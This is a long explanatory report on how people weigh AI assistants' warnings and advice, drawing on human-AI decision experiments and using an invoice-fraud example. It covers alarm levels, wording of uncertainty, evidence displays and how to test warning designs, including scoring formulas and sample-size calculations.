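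Other results on whether people do better by judging before they see the AI's view are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which judging first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no difference. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts improved much more when they used the AI to check their finished work than when they had it from the start, but many preferred having it from the start.

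The same stubbornness may explain why the film experiments seem to contradict older judge-advisor experiments, in which people typically move only about a third of the way toward an advisor's estimate. Marcoccia and colleagues find their own participants' deference striking by comparison. Judge-advisor experiments usually ask for the person's own estimate first, while the film participants could see the AI's answer before giving their own. The tasks differ in other ways too, so order is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

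### Other ways to force reflection

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared having people judge before seeing the AI's suggestion with two lighter methods: making them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showing it only if they clicked a button. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

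| How people saw the AI's suggestion | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 42% | 49% |
| At once | 56% | 8% |
| After one of the three methods | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, 48% of people who were forced to reflect removed the ingredient it suggested, compared with 64% of those who weren't. But they still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three methods of forcing reflection didn't differ clearly, so a short wait may help about as much as giving a provisional answer.

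Forced reflection didn't improve overall results across the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who had to reflect were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. Like the radiologists, they avoided more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice.

People found a system more complex when it made them reflect. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard, though they liked the methods less than others did. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced reflection could widen the gap between these people and everyone else.

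Judging first also takes time, which people don't always have. Half of Zhi and colleagues' participants had only 10 minutes to read the documents and write their essay. Among them, those who had a chatbot from the start did better than those who began alone. They averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. People who began alone tended to write better essays, and those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the chatbot's drawbacks.

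### When the assistant interrupts

Judging before seeing the AI's view works best when someone would examine every case anyway. A radiologist has to read each scan whether or not the AI flags it, so the software can wait to show its result until she has finished. This order may also protect her if a patient later sues.

Most invoices don't get that kind of attention. At two minutes per careful reading, a clerk would need about 19 hours to read the 575 invoices that the first assistant flags and more than 330 hours to read all 10,000. The company uses the assistant so that she doesn't have to read them all.

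The assistant could hide its flag and ask, "What do you make of this invoice?" But if it asks only about invoices it has flagged, she will soon learn that being asked means the invoice was flagged. Mixing in other invoices only partly solves this. Suppose the assistant asks about all 575 flagged invoices and another 575 chosen at random from the rest. About 7% of these would be fraudulent, compared with 1% of all invoices, so being asked should still make her more suspicious. She would also have twice as many invoices to read.

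People can't always give their own judgment first. A pilot who hears a collision alarm has no time to write down whether she thinks another aircraft is close. Someone who has just typed a question into a search engine has no view yet when an AI summary appears above the results.

An assistant that interrupts someone at the end of a task is less likely to displace that person's reasoning. If the clerk has just approved an invoice, she has already formed a provisional judgment before she sees the warning. But she may have approved it with hardly a glance, in which case there was little reasoning to displace. If she did examine it carefully, she may be as reluctant to reconsider as the veterinary radiologists were, even when the warning is right.

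## How should an assistant present a warning it has little confidence in?

Before an assistant warns the clerk, its designers have to decide whether the warning is worth her time and what she should believe after reading it. When the first invoice assistant flags an invoice, she should put the chance of fraud near 14% and still look for her own reasons to pay or hold it.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of industrial alarms, loan scores and fact-checking tools, where people judge one case after another. A chat assistant may raise a doubt only once, in the middle of other work, so these results only partly apply to it.

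### Whether to warn at all

A warning is worth showing if it could change what a sensible reader does. Given the 2% threshold for checking an invoice, the company should show the first assistant's flags and switch off the second assistant.

That threshold works only if the clerk has time for every check. Suppose she has time for only 100. If she picks 100 of the first assistant's 575 flags at random, she should find about 14 frauds. But suppose the assistant can separate its flags into 50 that are 90% likely to be right and 525 that are just under 7% likely to be right. If it shows her the 50 strongest first, she should find 45 frauds in those and about three more in the next 50. The remaining flags are still above the threshold, but showing all 575 at once would make the best ones harder to find.

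Showing fewer warnings can reduce the number of problems people miss. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared several alarm systems while people also worked on a second task. A strict alarm, which sounded only when its evidence was fairly strong, missed more problems by itself than a lenient one. Yet people using the strict alarm missed the fewest problems overall, presumably because they took it more seriously.

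An assistant's opinion may also add little when it is close to 50–50. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had about 2,000 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In two of the arrangements they tested, the computer decided the statements on which the AI was confident, and people judged the rest. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's probability for each remaining statement, and 74.7% when they saw only the average for all of them.

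The first invoice assistant's flags are still worth showing, because a 14% chance of fraud is 14 times the base rate, even if it sounds like low confidence.

A chat assistant looking at one invoice usually doesn't know how many warnings other software has shown the clerk that day. If it mentions only its stronger doubts, she may also start to treat its silence as approval. A list of minor observations that she can open when she wants might help with both problems, but this is an inference, and the list may not help if she never opens it.

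### Words or numbers

"This invoice may be fraudulent" is true whether the chance of fraud is 1% or 90%. Readers have to guess the probability, and their guess can be far from what the designer meant, as happened with "more likely" in the age-guessing experiment.

Hedges can also lower people's trust in an AI without helping them see when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but didn't improve accuracy. A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If an assistant adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

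Numbers are more precise, but many different numbers accurately describe the same assistant:

| Figure for the first invoice assistant | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 95% | Share of all invoices it classifies correctly |
| 80% | Share of frauds it flags |
| 94% | Precision if half the invoices were fraudulent |
| 14% | Share of its flags that are right at this company |

A clerk who reads "fraud detected, 95% accurate" will probably think the invoice is almost certainly fraudulent, but the accuracy figure isn't the probability of fraud. A clearer warning is "About 14 in 100 invoices flagged like this turn out to be fraudulent," because it gives that probability and shows that it applies to flagged invoices.

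The figure has limits. The clerk can't simply average it with another assistant's, and it leaves out anything she has noticed herself.

Stating the AI's accuracy made little difference in the age experiment. It may help more with a clerk who reads a flag as "probably fraud", since she has more to learn from the number, but that is untested. The mock-jury experiments suggest that an error rate may also protect people who sensibly overrule a flag.

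Experience will probably matter more than any stated figure. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but its observed accuracy more strongly affected whether they accepted its answers. If the clerk reads "14 in 100" and finds nothing wrong in her first 50 checks, she will probably stop believing the number, with good reason.

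A confidence score for each case doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong classifications. However, the researchers had deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, so misleading scores were partly to blame.

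Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) offer one reason why people struggle with such scores. They argue that there is a limit to how much even a rational person can benefit from an AI's confidence if it is poorly aligned with her confidence in her own judgment.

### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm sorts its warnings by how probable the danger is. It might show red for "too high", amber for "probably too high" and yellow for "potentially too high". The clerk can then tell strong warnings from weak ones without having to interpret a percentage.

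In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in 2014 with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues also used. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and all three versions of the alarm raised the same 68 alerts. One version showed every alert in red, and 43% of them were right. The three-level version (counting green for "ok") showed 16 red alerts, right 88% of the time, and 52 yellow ones, right 29% of the time. The four-level version split the yellow alerts into 18 amber ones, right half the time, and 34 yellow ones, right 18% of the time.

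Students with the plain alarm acted on 38 of the 68 alerts. Students with the three-level alarm acted on all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. Students with the four-level alarm acted on all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones, and only one of the 34 yellow ones.

The table shows consequences estimated from these rates. The students had no other information about the containers, so they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The last column shows the lowest average number of errors possible with each alarm when both kinds of error are equally bad.

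| Levels | Needless repairs | Flagged faults missed | Total errors | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 22 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| Three | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Four | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 |

Measured errors also fell with each added alarm level. The graded alarms clearly reduced needless repairs, but the differences in missed faults could have been due to chance.

The fourth level shouldn't have helped, since a perfect decision-maker would make about 17 errors with either graded alarm. The students did better with four levels because the alarm showed them which warnings to ignore. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were treating yellow as green, in which case a stricter two-level alarm would work just as well. Zirk and colleagues' later comparison supports this. Compared with a lenient two-level alarm, the four-level and strict two-level alarms made people better at telling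 real problems from false ones, but the three-level alarm did not.

In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found that people made more correct decisions with four or five warning levels than with three, but they found no clear difference between four and five.

Other experiments found no benefit. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision alarm with or without an amber "maybe" level, and the extra level didn't help overall. In their first experiment, the amber alert appeared for 10 of 47 conflicts and 11 of 36 safe passes, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, so it was slight evidence that the other aircraft would pass safely. By the researchers' own measure, the graded alarm was also slightly worse at detecting conflicts than the two-level one. That experiment is therefore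 a poor test of whether a useful middle level would help.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students searched baggage images for weapons. Graded alarms did no better overall than simple ones. When the system was right 90% of the time, graded alarms did worse than simple ones, and people using them were less accurate than the system alone. However, the study had only six participants at each level of reliability. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also found no advantage for graded alarms when checking an alert became a greater burden.

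Levels therefore seem most useful when they separate warnings that deserve different responses. For the invoices, the 50 flags rated at 90% could call for holding the payment, and the 525 rated at just under 7% could call for a quick check. A chat assistant would also have to use its labels consistently. The students in the chemical plant practised on 100 containers and then saw the true precision of each colour, whereas someone who sees "low concern" only once has to guess what it means.

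### The case for less detail

Readers who misjudge probabilities may do better with less information. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing an AI's score with a message that shows only whether the score is above or below a chosen threshold. The threshold should be roughly the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would change her decision.

Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 35%, while an AI that has all her information and more puts it at 60%. She should approve the loan, but she averages the two figures, gets 47.5% and refuses it. Now suppose she sees only that the AI's figure is above 50%. If she takes it to be about 80%, the average for applicants the AI puts above 50%, the two figures average 57.5% and she approves the loan.

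The same message can also cause mistakes. If she starts at 15% and the AI's score is 95, she averages the exact numbers to get 55% and approves. With the coarse message, she gets 47.5% and refuses. Whether coarse messages help overall depends on which situation is more common.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who each judged 50 applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision:

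| What the specialists saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

People also spent about three seconds less per application when they saw the message with the right threshold than when they saw the full score. With badly placed thresholds, they did about as well as without the AI.

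But the specialists would have been right 82% of the time if they had just followed the AI, because nothing they knew improved on its score. The coarse message worked by making them defer more, which is risky unless the AI's score already reflects everything the person knows. A clerk who has already phoned the supplier should be able to set a flag aside, and a coarse message makes it harder for her to see how weak the flag was.

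Showing less detail also didn't improve accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. When people had to judge every statement themselves, they were right about as often with only three possible values (24%, 57% and 81%) as with the AI's exact probabilities, 72.5% versus 72.3% of the time. Without the AI's assessments, they were right 68.9% of the time.

For invoices, Dreyfuss and Hoong's idea is useful for choosing the threshold. Checking an invoice pays off when the chance of fraud is above 2%, so the simplest good message is "worth checking". The word "fraud" would suggest a much higher threshold than the one the assistant uses.

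### Verdict or evidence

A warning can state the assistant's conclusion, or it can show what the assistant noticed and let readers draw their own. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied both in a fact-checking task with 208 people. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

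One group also got an explanation of the verdict. A second got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third got no real explanation. The researchers expected the explanations of uncertainty to protect people from wrong verdicts, but the type of explanation made no reliable difference:

| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
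|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The explanations didn't affect people's confidence or their trust in the AI either. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and hard to follow. The example Warren and colleagues print lists three short extracts and describes how each raised or lowered the AI's certainty, which is a lot to work through for one claim. Earlier, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) asked 12 people to rank explanations of this kind, but rankings don't show whether the explanations improve decisions.

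Participants reported relying on the documents in 68% of decisions, compared with 52% for the explanations and 31% for the certainty percentage. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28% of the time. Convenience may explain the difference, since these documents opened on the same screen.

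People may have read the explanations in place of some of the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more also used the documents less.

The experiment can't show that evidence improves decisions, because every group had it. The task also encouraged people to read the evidence, since they had little else to do for up to five minutes per claim. And people can trust evidence for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier findings that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

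The reason a chat assistant gives for a warning may not be what caused it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. Showing the clerk something she can verify, such as two different account numbers side by side, is therefore safer than describing the assistant's own reasoning. If the numbers do differ, that fact is useful to her whatever caused the warning.

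Showing the evidence also helps the clerk avoid double counting, because she can see whether the assistant has found something new or something she has already checked.

Adding an instruction to a verdict can influence people in another way. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people for whom going against a recommendation is itself a drawback, such as a doctor who fears blame for skipping a test that an algorithm advised. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied judges' bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. An assistant with little confidence should therefore be careful about adding "do not pay" to a warning. It can still ask for a check, which is worthwhile even at 14%.

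### When "unsure" makes people believe more

Admitting uncertainty can also mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact check of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 chatbot.

When the chatbot's fact check of a false headline was inconclusive, the share of people who believed the headline was 9 percentage points higher than among participants who saw no fact checks. Overall, the chatbot's fact checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, but fact checks written by humans did.

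The 9-point increase comes from only two headlines, so it could reflect something peculiar to them. The wording may also have contributed. The chatbot's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which readers could take as mild support.

Another explanation is that readers may have sensibly taken "unsure" as evidence that a headline was true. The chatbot was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and only two of the 20 false ones, so "unsure" had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being true. A reader who noticed that the chatbot called most false headlines false could sensibly become more inclined to believe the ones it didn't. She would then be wrong about the two false headlines it was unsure about, for the same reason that a radiologist can be wrong after following a good AI's false flag.

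More recent fact-checking experiments suggest that showing an AI's uncertainty isn't always harmful. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 47% of the time when its certainty was low and 63% when it was high. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's uncertain probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the chance at 50%, so people seem to do more of their own searching when the AI is uncertain. Neither experiment tested the bare word "unsure", so DeVerna and colleagues' result could still hold for that wording.

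The word "unsure" can also make a rare problem seem too likely. A clerk who reads "I'm not sure whether this is fraud" may put the chance near 50%, which is far too high for either assistant's flags.

### Does the assistant know how often it is right?

An assistant can't honestly display "14 in 100" unless someone has counted how often such warnings turn out to be correct. A language model's own numbers are a poor substitute for that count because they can measure quite different things.

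In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one claim had the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. This score was based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's output was split between the two answers. If it had been the probability that the claim was false, the verdict should have been "True". In one common version of such a score, a model that puts 81.5% on "False" and 18.5% on "True" has a certainty of 31%. Someone who read that as a 31% chance of being right would badly underrate the verdict.

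Agarwal and colleagues needed a lot of data to give people figures they could take at face value. They asked GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, whether each of 41,969 statements was true and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then divided the results into 200 groups and calculated the share of statements in each group that were true. Participants saw these shares instead of the model's raw output.

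A company could do something similar on a smaller scale with its invoices. If the clerk checks 100 flags and finds 14 frauds, the true precision is probably between about 9% and 22%. The assistant could honestly report this as "roughly one in seven so far." The company would need to keep counting, since precision changes when the mix of suppliers or the software changes. If the clerk missed frauds among the flagged invoices, the figure would be too low.

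A general chat assistant rarely has such a record. It may raise a particular concern once and get no information about the outcome. More capable models will probably raise fewer false concerns, but they will still have no figure for how common fraud is at this company. Without a record of past outcomes, the assistant should leave out the percentage and describe what it found.

### Three versions of the invoice warning

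Suppose the first assistant's warning currently reads:

> Possible fraud detected. Do not pay.

The first rewrite replaces the accusation and the instruction with a request for a check:

> Worth checking before you pay. Most invoices flagged like this turn out to be fine.

This message gives the action worth taking at 14% and makes clear that the invoice is probably legitimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment supports setting a simple message at the point where the decision should change, and the bail study gives a reason to drop "do not pay". The exact wording is an inference. The second sentence could also give a busy clerk an excuse to skip the check.

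The second rewrite adds a number:

> Worth checking before you pay. About 14 in 100 invoices flagged like this turn out to be fraudulent.

"Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the clerk should treat those very differently. The number is also high enough for the clerk to see why a check is worthwhile. But the age experiment suggests the effect will be small, and nobody has tested whether this wording helps. If nobody has counted the outcomes, the assistant should leave the sentence out.

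The third starts with what the assistant noticed and ends with a way to find out more:

> The bank details on this invoice differ from those on the supplier's last one. About 14 in 100 invoices flagged like this are fraudulent. You can check by calling the supplier on the number you already have on file.

Warren and colleagues' results suggest that people will use evidence if it is in front of them. Manzey and colleagues found that people largely stopped ignoring alarms when they could check them. This message might therefore help the clerk make better decisions about invoices, or think more about them, but that is an inference from those results. If the company has a separate count for changed bank details, the message should use that count instead of the overall 14.

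The third version also takes longer to read. An extra eight seconds on each of 575 flags adds up to about 77 minutes. The company could show only the first sentence and put the others behind a button, but then some clerks would never see them.

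## How can the presentation of a warning be tested?

Nobody has tested whether the rewritten invoice warnings work better than the original. A test has to measure whether people give a flag the weight it deserves, and whether they keep looking and thinking for themselves after seeing it. A warning could achieve one without the other, so each needs a separate task.

### Scoring the weight of a flag

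To measure weight, a researcher asks people how likely fraud is before they see the flag and again afterwards. The change in odds implies a likelihood ratio, which the researcher compares with the flag's true ratio:

**score = log(implied likelihood ratio) / log(true likelihood ratio)**

A score of 1 means the person gave the flag the right weight, and 0 means they ignored it. A score above 1 means they gave it too much weight, and a negative score means they shifted their judgment in the wrong direction.

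Suppose a clerk raises her estimate from 1% to 40% after a flag from the first invoice assistant. Her odds have risen from 1:99 to 2:3, so she has acted as if the ratio were 66 when it is 16. Dividing the natural logarithm of 66 (4.19) by that of 16 (2.77) gives a score of about 1.5. If she had stopped at 14%, she would have scored 1. Augenblick and colleagues use the same quantity as the weight a person puts on a signal in their model of the card experiments.

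Low base rates make the score awkward to use. When the second assistant, whose ratio is 1.2, flags an invoice, the right answer is 1.2%. On a slider that moves in whole percentages, the clerk must choose between 1%, which scores 0, and 2%, which scores 3.9. Asking how many of 10,000 such invoices would be fraudulent avoids this problem. Even then, when a flag is very weak, small changes in the clerk's estimate produce large scores, so researchers should also report the implied ratio and the change in percentage points.

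Answers of 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so the researcher has to replace them with less extreme values, and the choice of value affects the result. If the researcher replaces 0% with 1 in 1,000, someone who moves from 0% to 32% has an implied ratio of about 470. With 1 in 10,000, the ratio is about 4,700. Medians help because a few extreme values hardly affect them.

Averages can also hide how individuals responded. If half the clerks stay at 1% and half jump to 50%, their average belief is 25.5%, which by itself would score 1.27 and suggest overweighting. But the average of their individual scores, 0 and 1.66, is 0.83, which suggests underweighting. No clerk has either average score, so the results should show the whole spread, including how many people didn't change their belief.

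The age-guessing experiment is a good model for the rest of the set-up. Its payment rule rewarded honest answers, and its slider had no preset position that might pull people toward a particular number.

### Why weight of advice isn't enough

Weight of advice measures how far a person's estimate moves toward an advised number, so it can't be calculated for a bare flag. Even if the warning gives a figure of 14 in 100, the measure doesn't account for how strong the flag is. A clerk who raises an estimate from 1% to 14% has a weight of 1, and one who raises it from 1% to 40% has a weight of 3. Researchers who cap the measure at 1 would record the same result for both.

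This kind of trimming is common. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* trimmed 4.17% of the weights and had no value for another 4.64% because the person's first estimate already equalled the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average weight of 0.51 after leaving out such cases.

The measured weight of advice also depends on the method of averaging. Liu and Sinchaisri put the weight of the company AI's advice at 0.65 when they pooled all the rounds, but at 0.38 when they calculated a weight for each round and averaged those weights. Pooling gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's own estimate.

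### What asking for a first belief does

The score requires people to state a belief before they see the warning, but asking for one can change how they respond. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already given, as Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists did. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* suggests that this may make them think less about the advice. A test that always asks first may therefore underestimate a warning's effect in an office, where nobody asks the clerk for a probability before a banner appears.

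The question can also make people search harder. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers overall if they searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. But when the computer had correctly marked a cancer, they missed 11% of cancers if they searched first and 6% if the mark was there from the start.

To measure how asking for a first belief affects the final one, the researcher can ask half the participants in each condition for both beliefs and the other half for only the final one. If the final beliefs differ between the two halves, the first question has changed the result. For participants who gave no first belief, the researcher can instead use the base rate they were told or the average belief of people who saw no warning.

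People who see no warning should also answer as many times as everyone else. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who received advice stated a preference before the chat, while people without advice made only a final decision. A difference in donations between the two groups could come from the advice or from having stated a preference, though the donations hardly differed.

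### The conditions to compare

| Condition | Why include it |
|---|---|
| No warning | Shows what people believe and find by themselves |
| Bare flag: "Possible fraud detected" | Gives the rewritten versions something to beat |
| Request for a check | Tests dropping the accusation |
| Request plus "14 in 100" | Tests the number |
| Evidence, number and a way to check | Tests the longest version |
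| One of these messages, credited to a person | Shows whether the machine label matters |
| A flag that participants know is random | Shows how far people move when they shouldn't move at all |

The bare flag leaves out "Do not pay". If it included that instruction, a rewritten warning might do better only because it lacks the instruction. A company deciding whether to replace its current warning should also test that warning's exact wording.

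For the random flag, the score is undefined because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the researcher reports the implied ratio instead, which should be 1. Nearly all of Augenblick and colleagues' participants passed this test with cards, but people may do worse with a message like "Possible fraud detected" because it sounds more alarming than a playing card.

The messages credited to a person and to the assistant should be identical apart from the stated source. Bogert and colleagues did this with their crowd photographs by changing only the label on the advice. To avoid deceiving participants, the company could ask an experienced clerk to review the same invoices, then use only those that both the clerk and the assistant flagged, so that either label would be true. But a flag from both reviewers is stronger evidence than a flag from one, so the researcher would have to calculate a new likelihood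 ratio for these invoices.

In the belief task, participants should see the warning and the base rate but not the invoice. Otherwise the right ratio would depend on what each person had already noticed. For the version that describes changed bank details, the researcher needs a separate count of how often invoices with changed details turn out to be fraudulent, because that detail may be stronger or weaker evidence than an average flag.

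People who see only the bare flag don't know how accurate the assistant is. If their scores are far from 1, the message has left them with the wrong belief, but they may have reasoned well from the information they had.

### Separating two mistakes

A score of 1.5 doesn't show whether the clerk overrated the flag or neglected the base rate. To tell these apart, the researcher has to vary the base rate and the likelihood ratio separately and give participants the figures for both.

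The table compares two clerks who both answer 40% in the first row. One overrates flags and always scores 1.5. The other reads each flag's strength correctly but neglects the base rate, giving the logarithm of the starting odds only 69% of its proper weight.

| Base rate | Flag's true ratio | Correct belief | Overrates flags | Neglects the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 14% | 40% | 40% |
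| 1% | 4 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 20% | 16 | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 67% | 61% |

The two clerks' answers differ most in the third row, where the clerk who overrates flags gives the higher answer. She gives the lower answer in the second row. Someone who treats every flag as a 40% chance of fraud would answer 40% in all four rows.

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar check on language models that judged whether texts were written by AI. The researchers changed only the stated share of AI texts, from 20% to 80%, and compared the shift in the models' log odds with the 2.77 that Bayes' rule requires. Raising the invoice base rate from 1% to 20% should shift people's final log odds by 3.2, but the clerk who neglects the base rate shifts by only 2.2.

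The right remedy depends on what the person gets wrong. A clerk who forgets that fraud is rare may be helped by "14 in 100", since that figure already includes the base rate. If she thinks the assistant is more accurate than it is, she may need to see its track record.

### The planted-problem task

To measure displacement, the researcher plants a real problem that the assistant doesn't flag, next to a harmless detail that it does. If fewer people find the real problem than when there is no warning, the false flag has drawn attention away from it.

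Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, ran a simple version with 163 people, who looked for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls. For some participants, a red circle marked one of the letters. When a T was present, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for another. The important trials are those where a T was present but the circle was around an L:

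| Group | Found the T |
|---|---|
| No circles | 63% |
| Circle usually wrong | 62% |
| Circle usually right when there was a T | 42% |

So the false mark did harm only when people had reason to trust the marks. Circles also appeared on half the images without a T, so counting every image, a circle was right 37.5% of the time for the group with the better marks and 12.5% for the other. The 12.5% is close to the first invoice assistant's 14%, so people might search nearly as much with its flags as without them, though spotting a letter is very different from reading an invoice. Because the harm depended on how often the marks were right, the flags in a test need to be right about as often as the real ones. Otherwise, the test could show harm that wouldn't occur at work, or miss harm that would.

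In a test with invoices, each case could include the order, the delivery note and the supplier's previous invoice. In the critical cases, the assistant wrongly flags new bank details that a letter in the file confirms, but doesn't flag a bill for 60 chairs when only 50 arrived. Other cases should contain correct flags, no flags or no problems, so that people can't guess the pattern. Everyone should see the same documents, because otherwise a warning that describes the evidence could perform better just by giving people more information.

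The researcher then records three things.

A test can measure **whether people find the overcharge** by comparing them with people who saw the same invoice without a warning. Those who saw the warning may miss the overcharge because they stopped looking or because they ran out of time while checking the bank details, so the software should also record which documents they opened and for how long. Eye tracking gives more detail. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to study how people review code when some of it is labelled as AI-written, and spread planted faults evenly across the labelled and unlabelled parts.

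Participants explain in a sentence or two why they would pay or hold the invoice. Raters who don't know which warning each participant saw then count the reasons that weren't in the warning.

To measure how often people suspend judgment, the test needs an "I can't tell yet" option. It may be best not to ask about confidence in this part. People without AI said "I don't know" much less often in the film experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence than in the next one, where they didn't, and the researchers suspected that the question encouraged guessing. Suspending judgment isn't always a sign of careful thought, for example when someone only has to tell whether 60 is more than 50. The task should therefore include some invoices that the documents settle and some that they don't.

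The planted problem must be moderately hard to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If that few people find a problem without a warning, a warning can't lower the number much. A trial run can identify problems that about 70% of people find.

The effect may be stronger with written material than it was with the letters. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review reported almost no planted faults that the review had not already listed.

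*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) is the closest existing test of a warning's wording. Volunteers with no medical training searched mammograms for masses while red boxes marked suspicious areas, sometimes incorrectly. A mild notice that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. When half the images contained a mass, a stronger notice with instructions reduced misses after a wrong box, and people still benefited from correct boxes. When only 10% contained a mass, the stronger notice reduced false alarms but not misses. A wording that reduces misses in a test where problems are common may therefore not do so where they are rare.

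### How many people are needed

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the standard formula for sample size. It depends on the size of the difference, how much the answers vary, and two constants. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the constants are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose 70% of people find the overcharge without a warning and 60% find it with one:

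**people per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353**

A slightly different version of the formula gives 356, so about 355 people per condition is a sensible target, or nearly 2,500 across all seven conditions. Detecting a drop of 21 points, like the one Moher and colleagues found, would take only about 85 people per condition.

Comparing each of the three rewritten warnings with the bare flag creates three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the first constant to 2.39 and the number of people per condition to about 470.

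Each person can judge several critical invoices, but five answers from one person are worth less than five answers from different people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With m invoices each and a correlation of ρ between one person's answers, the number of people needed is

**people = 355 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m**

| Critical invoices per person | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
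|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | 355 |
| 5 | 128 | 213 |
| 10 | 100 | 196 |

Giving each person ten critical invoices instead of five only slightly reduces the number of participants needed, and it gives people more chances to notice an unflagged overcharge and start looking for others. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, people who received advice from an algorithm also became more confident in their own first guesses and spent less time on later questions. Five critical invoices among about forty would be a reasonable compromise, with a separate analysis of each person's first one.

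Comparisons of wording should show each wording to a separate group. Showing everyone both wordings and comparing each person's responses would require fewer people. If it cut the variance to 40% of its usual level, the test would need 40% as many. But a clerk who has read "14 in 100" will remember it when she sees the flag without a number.

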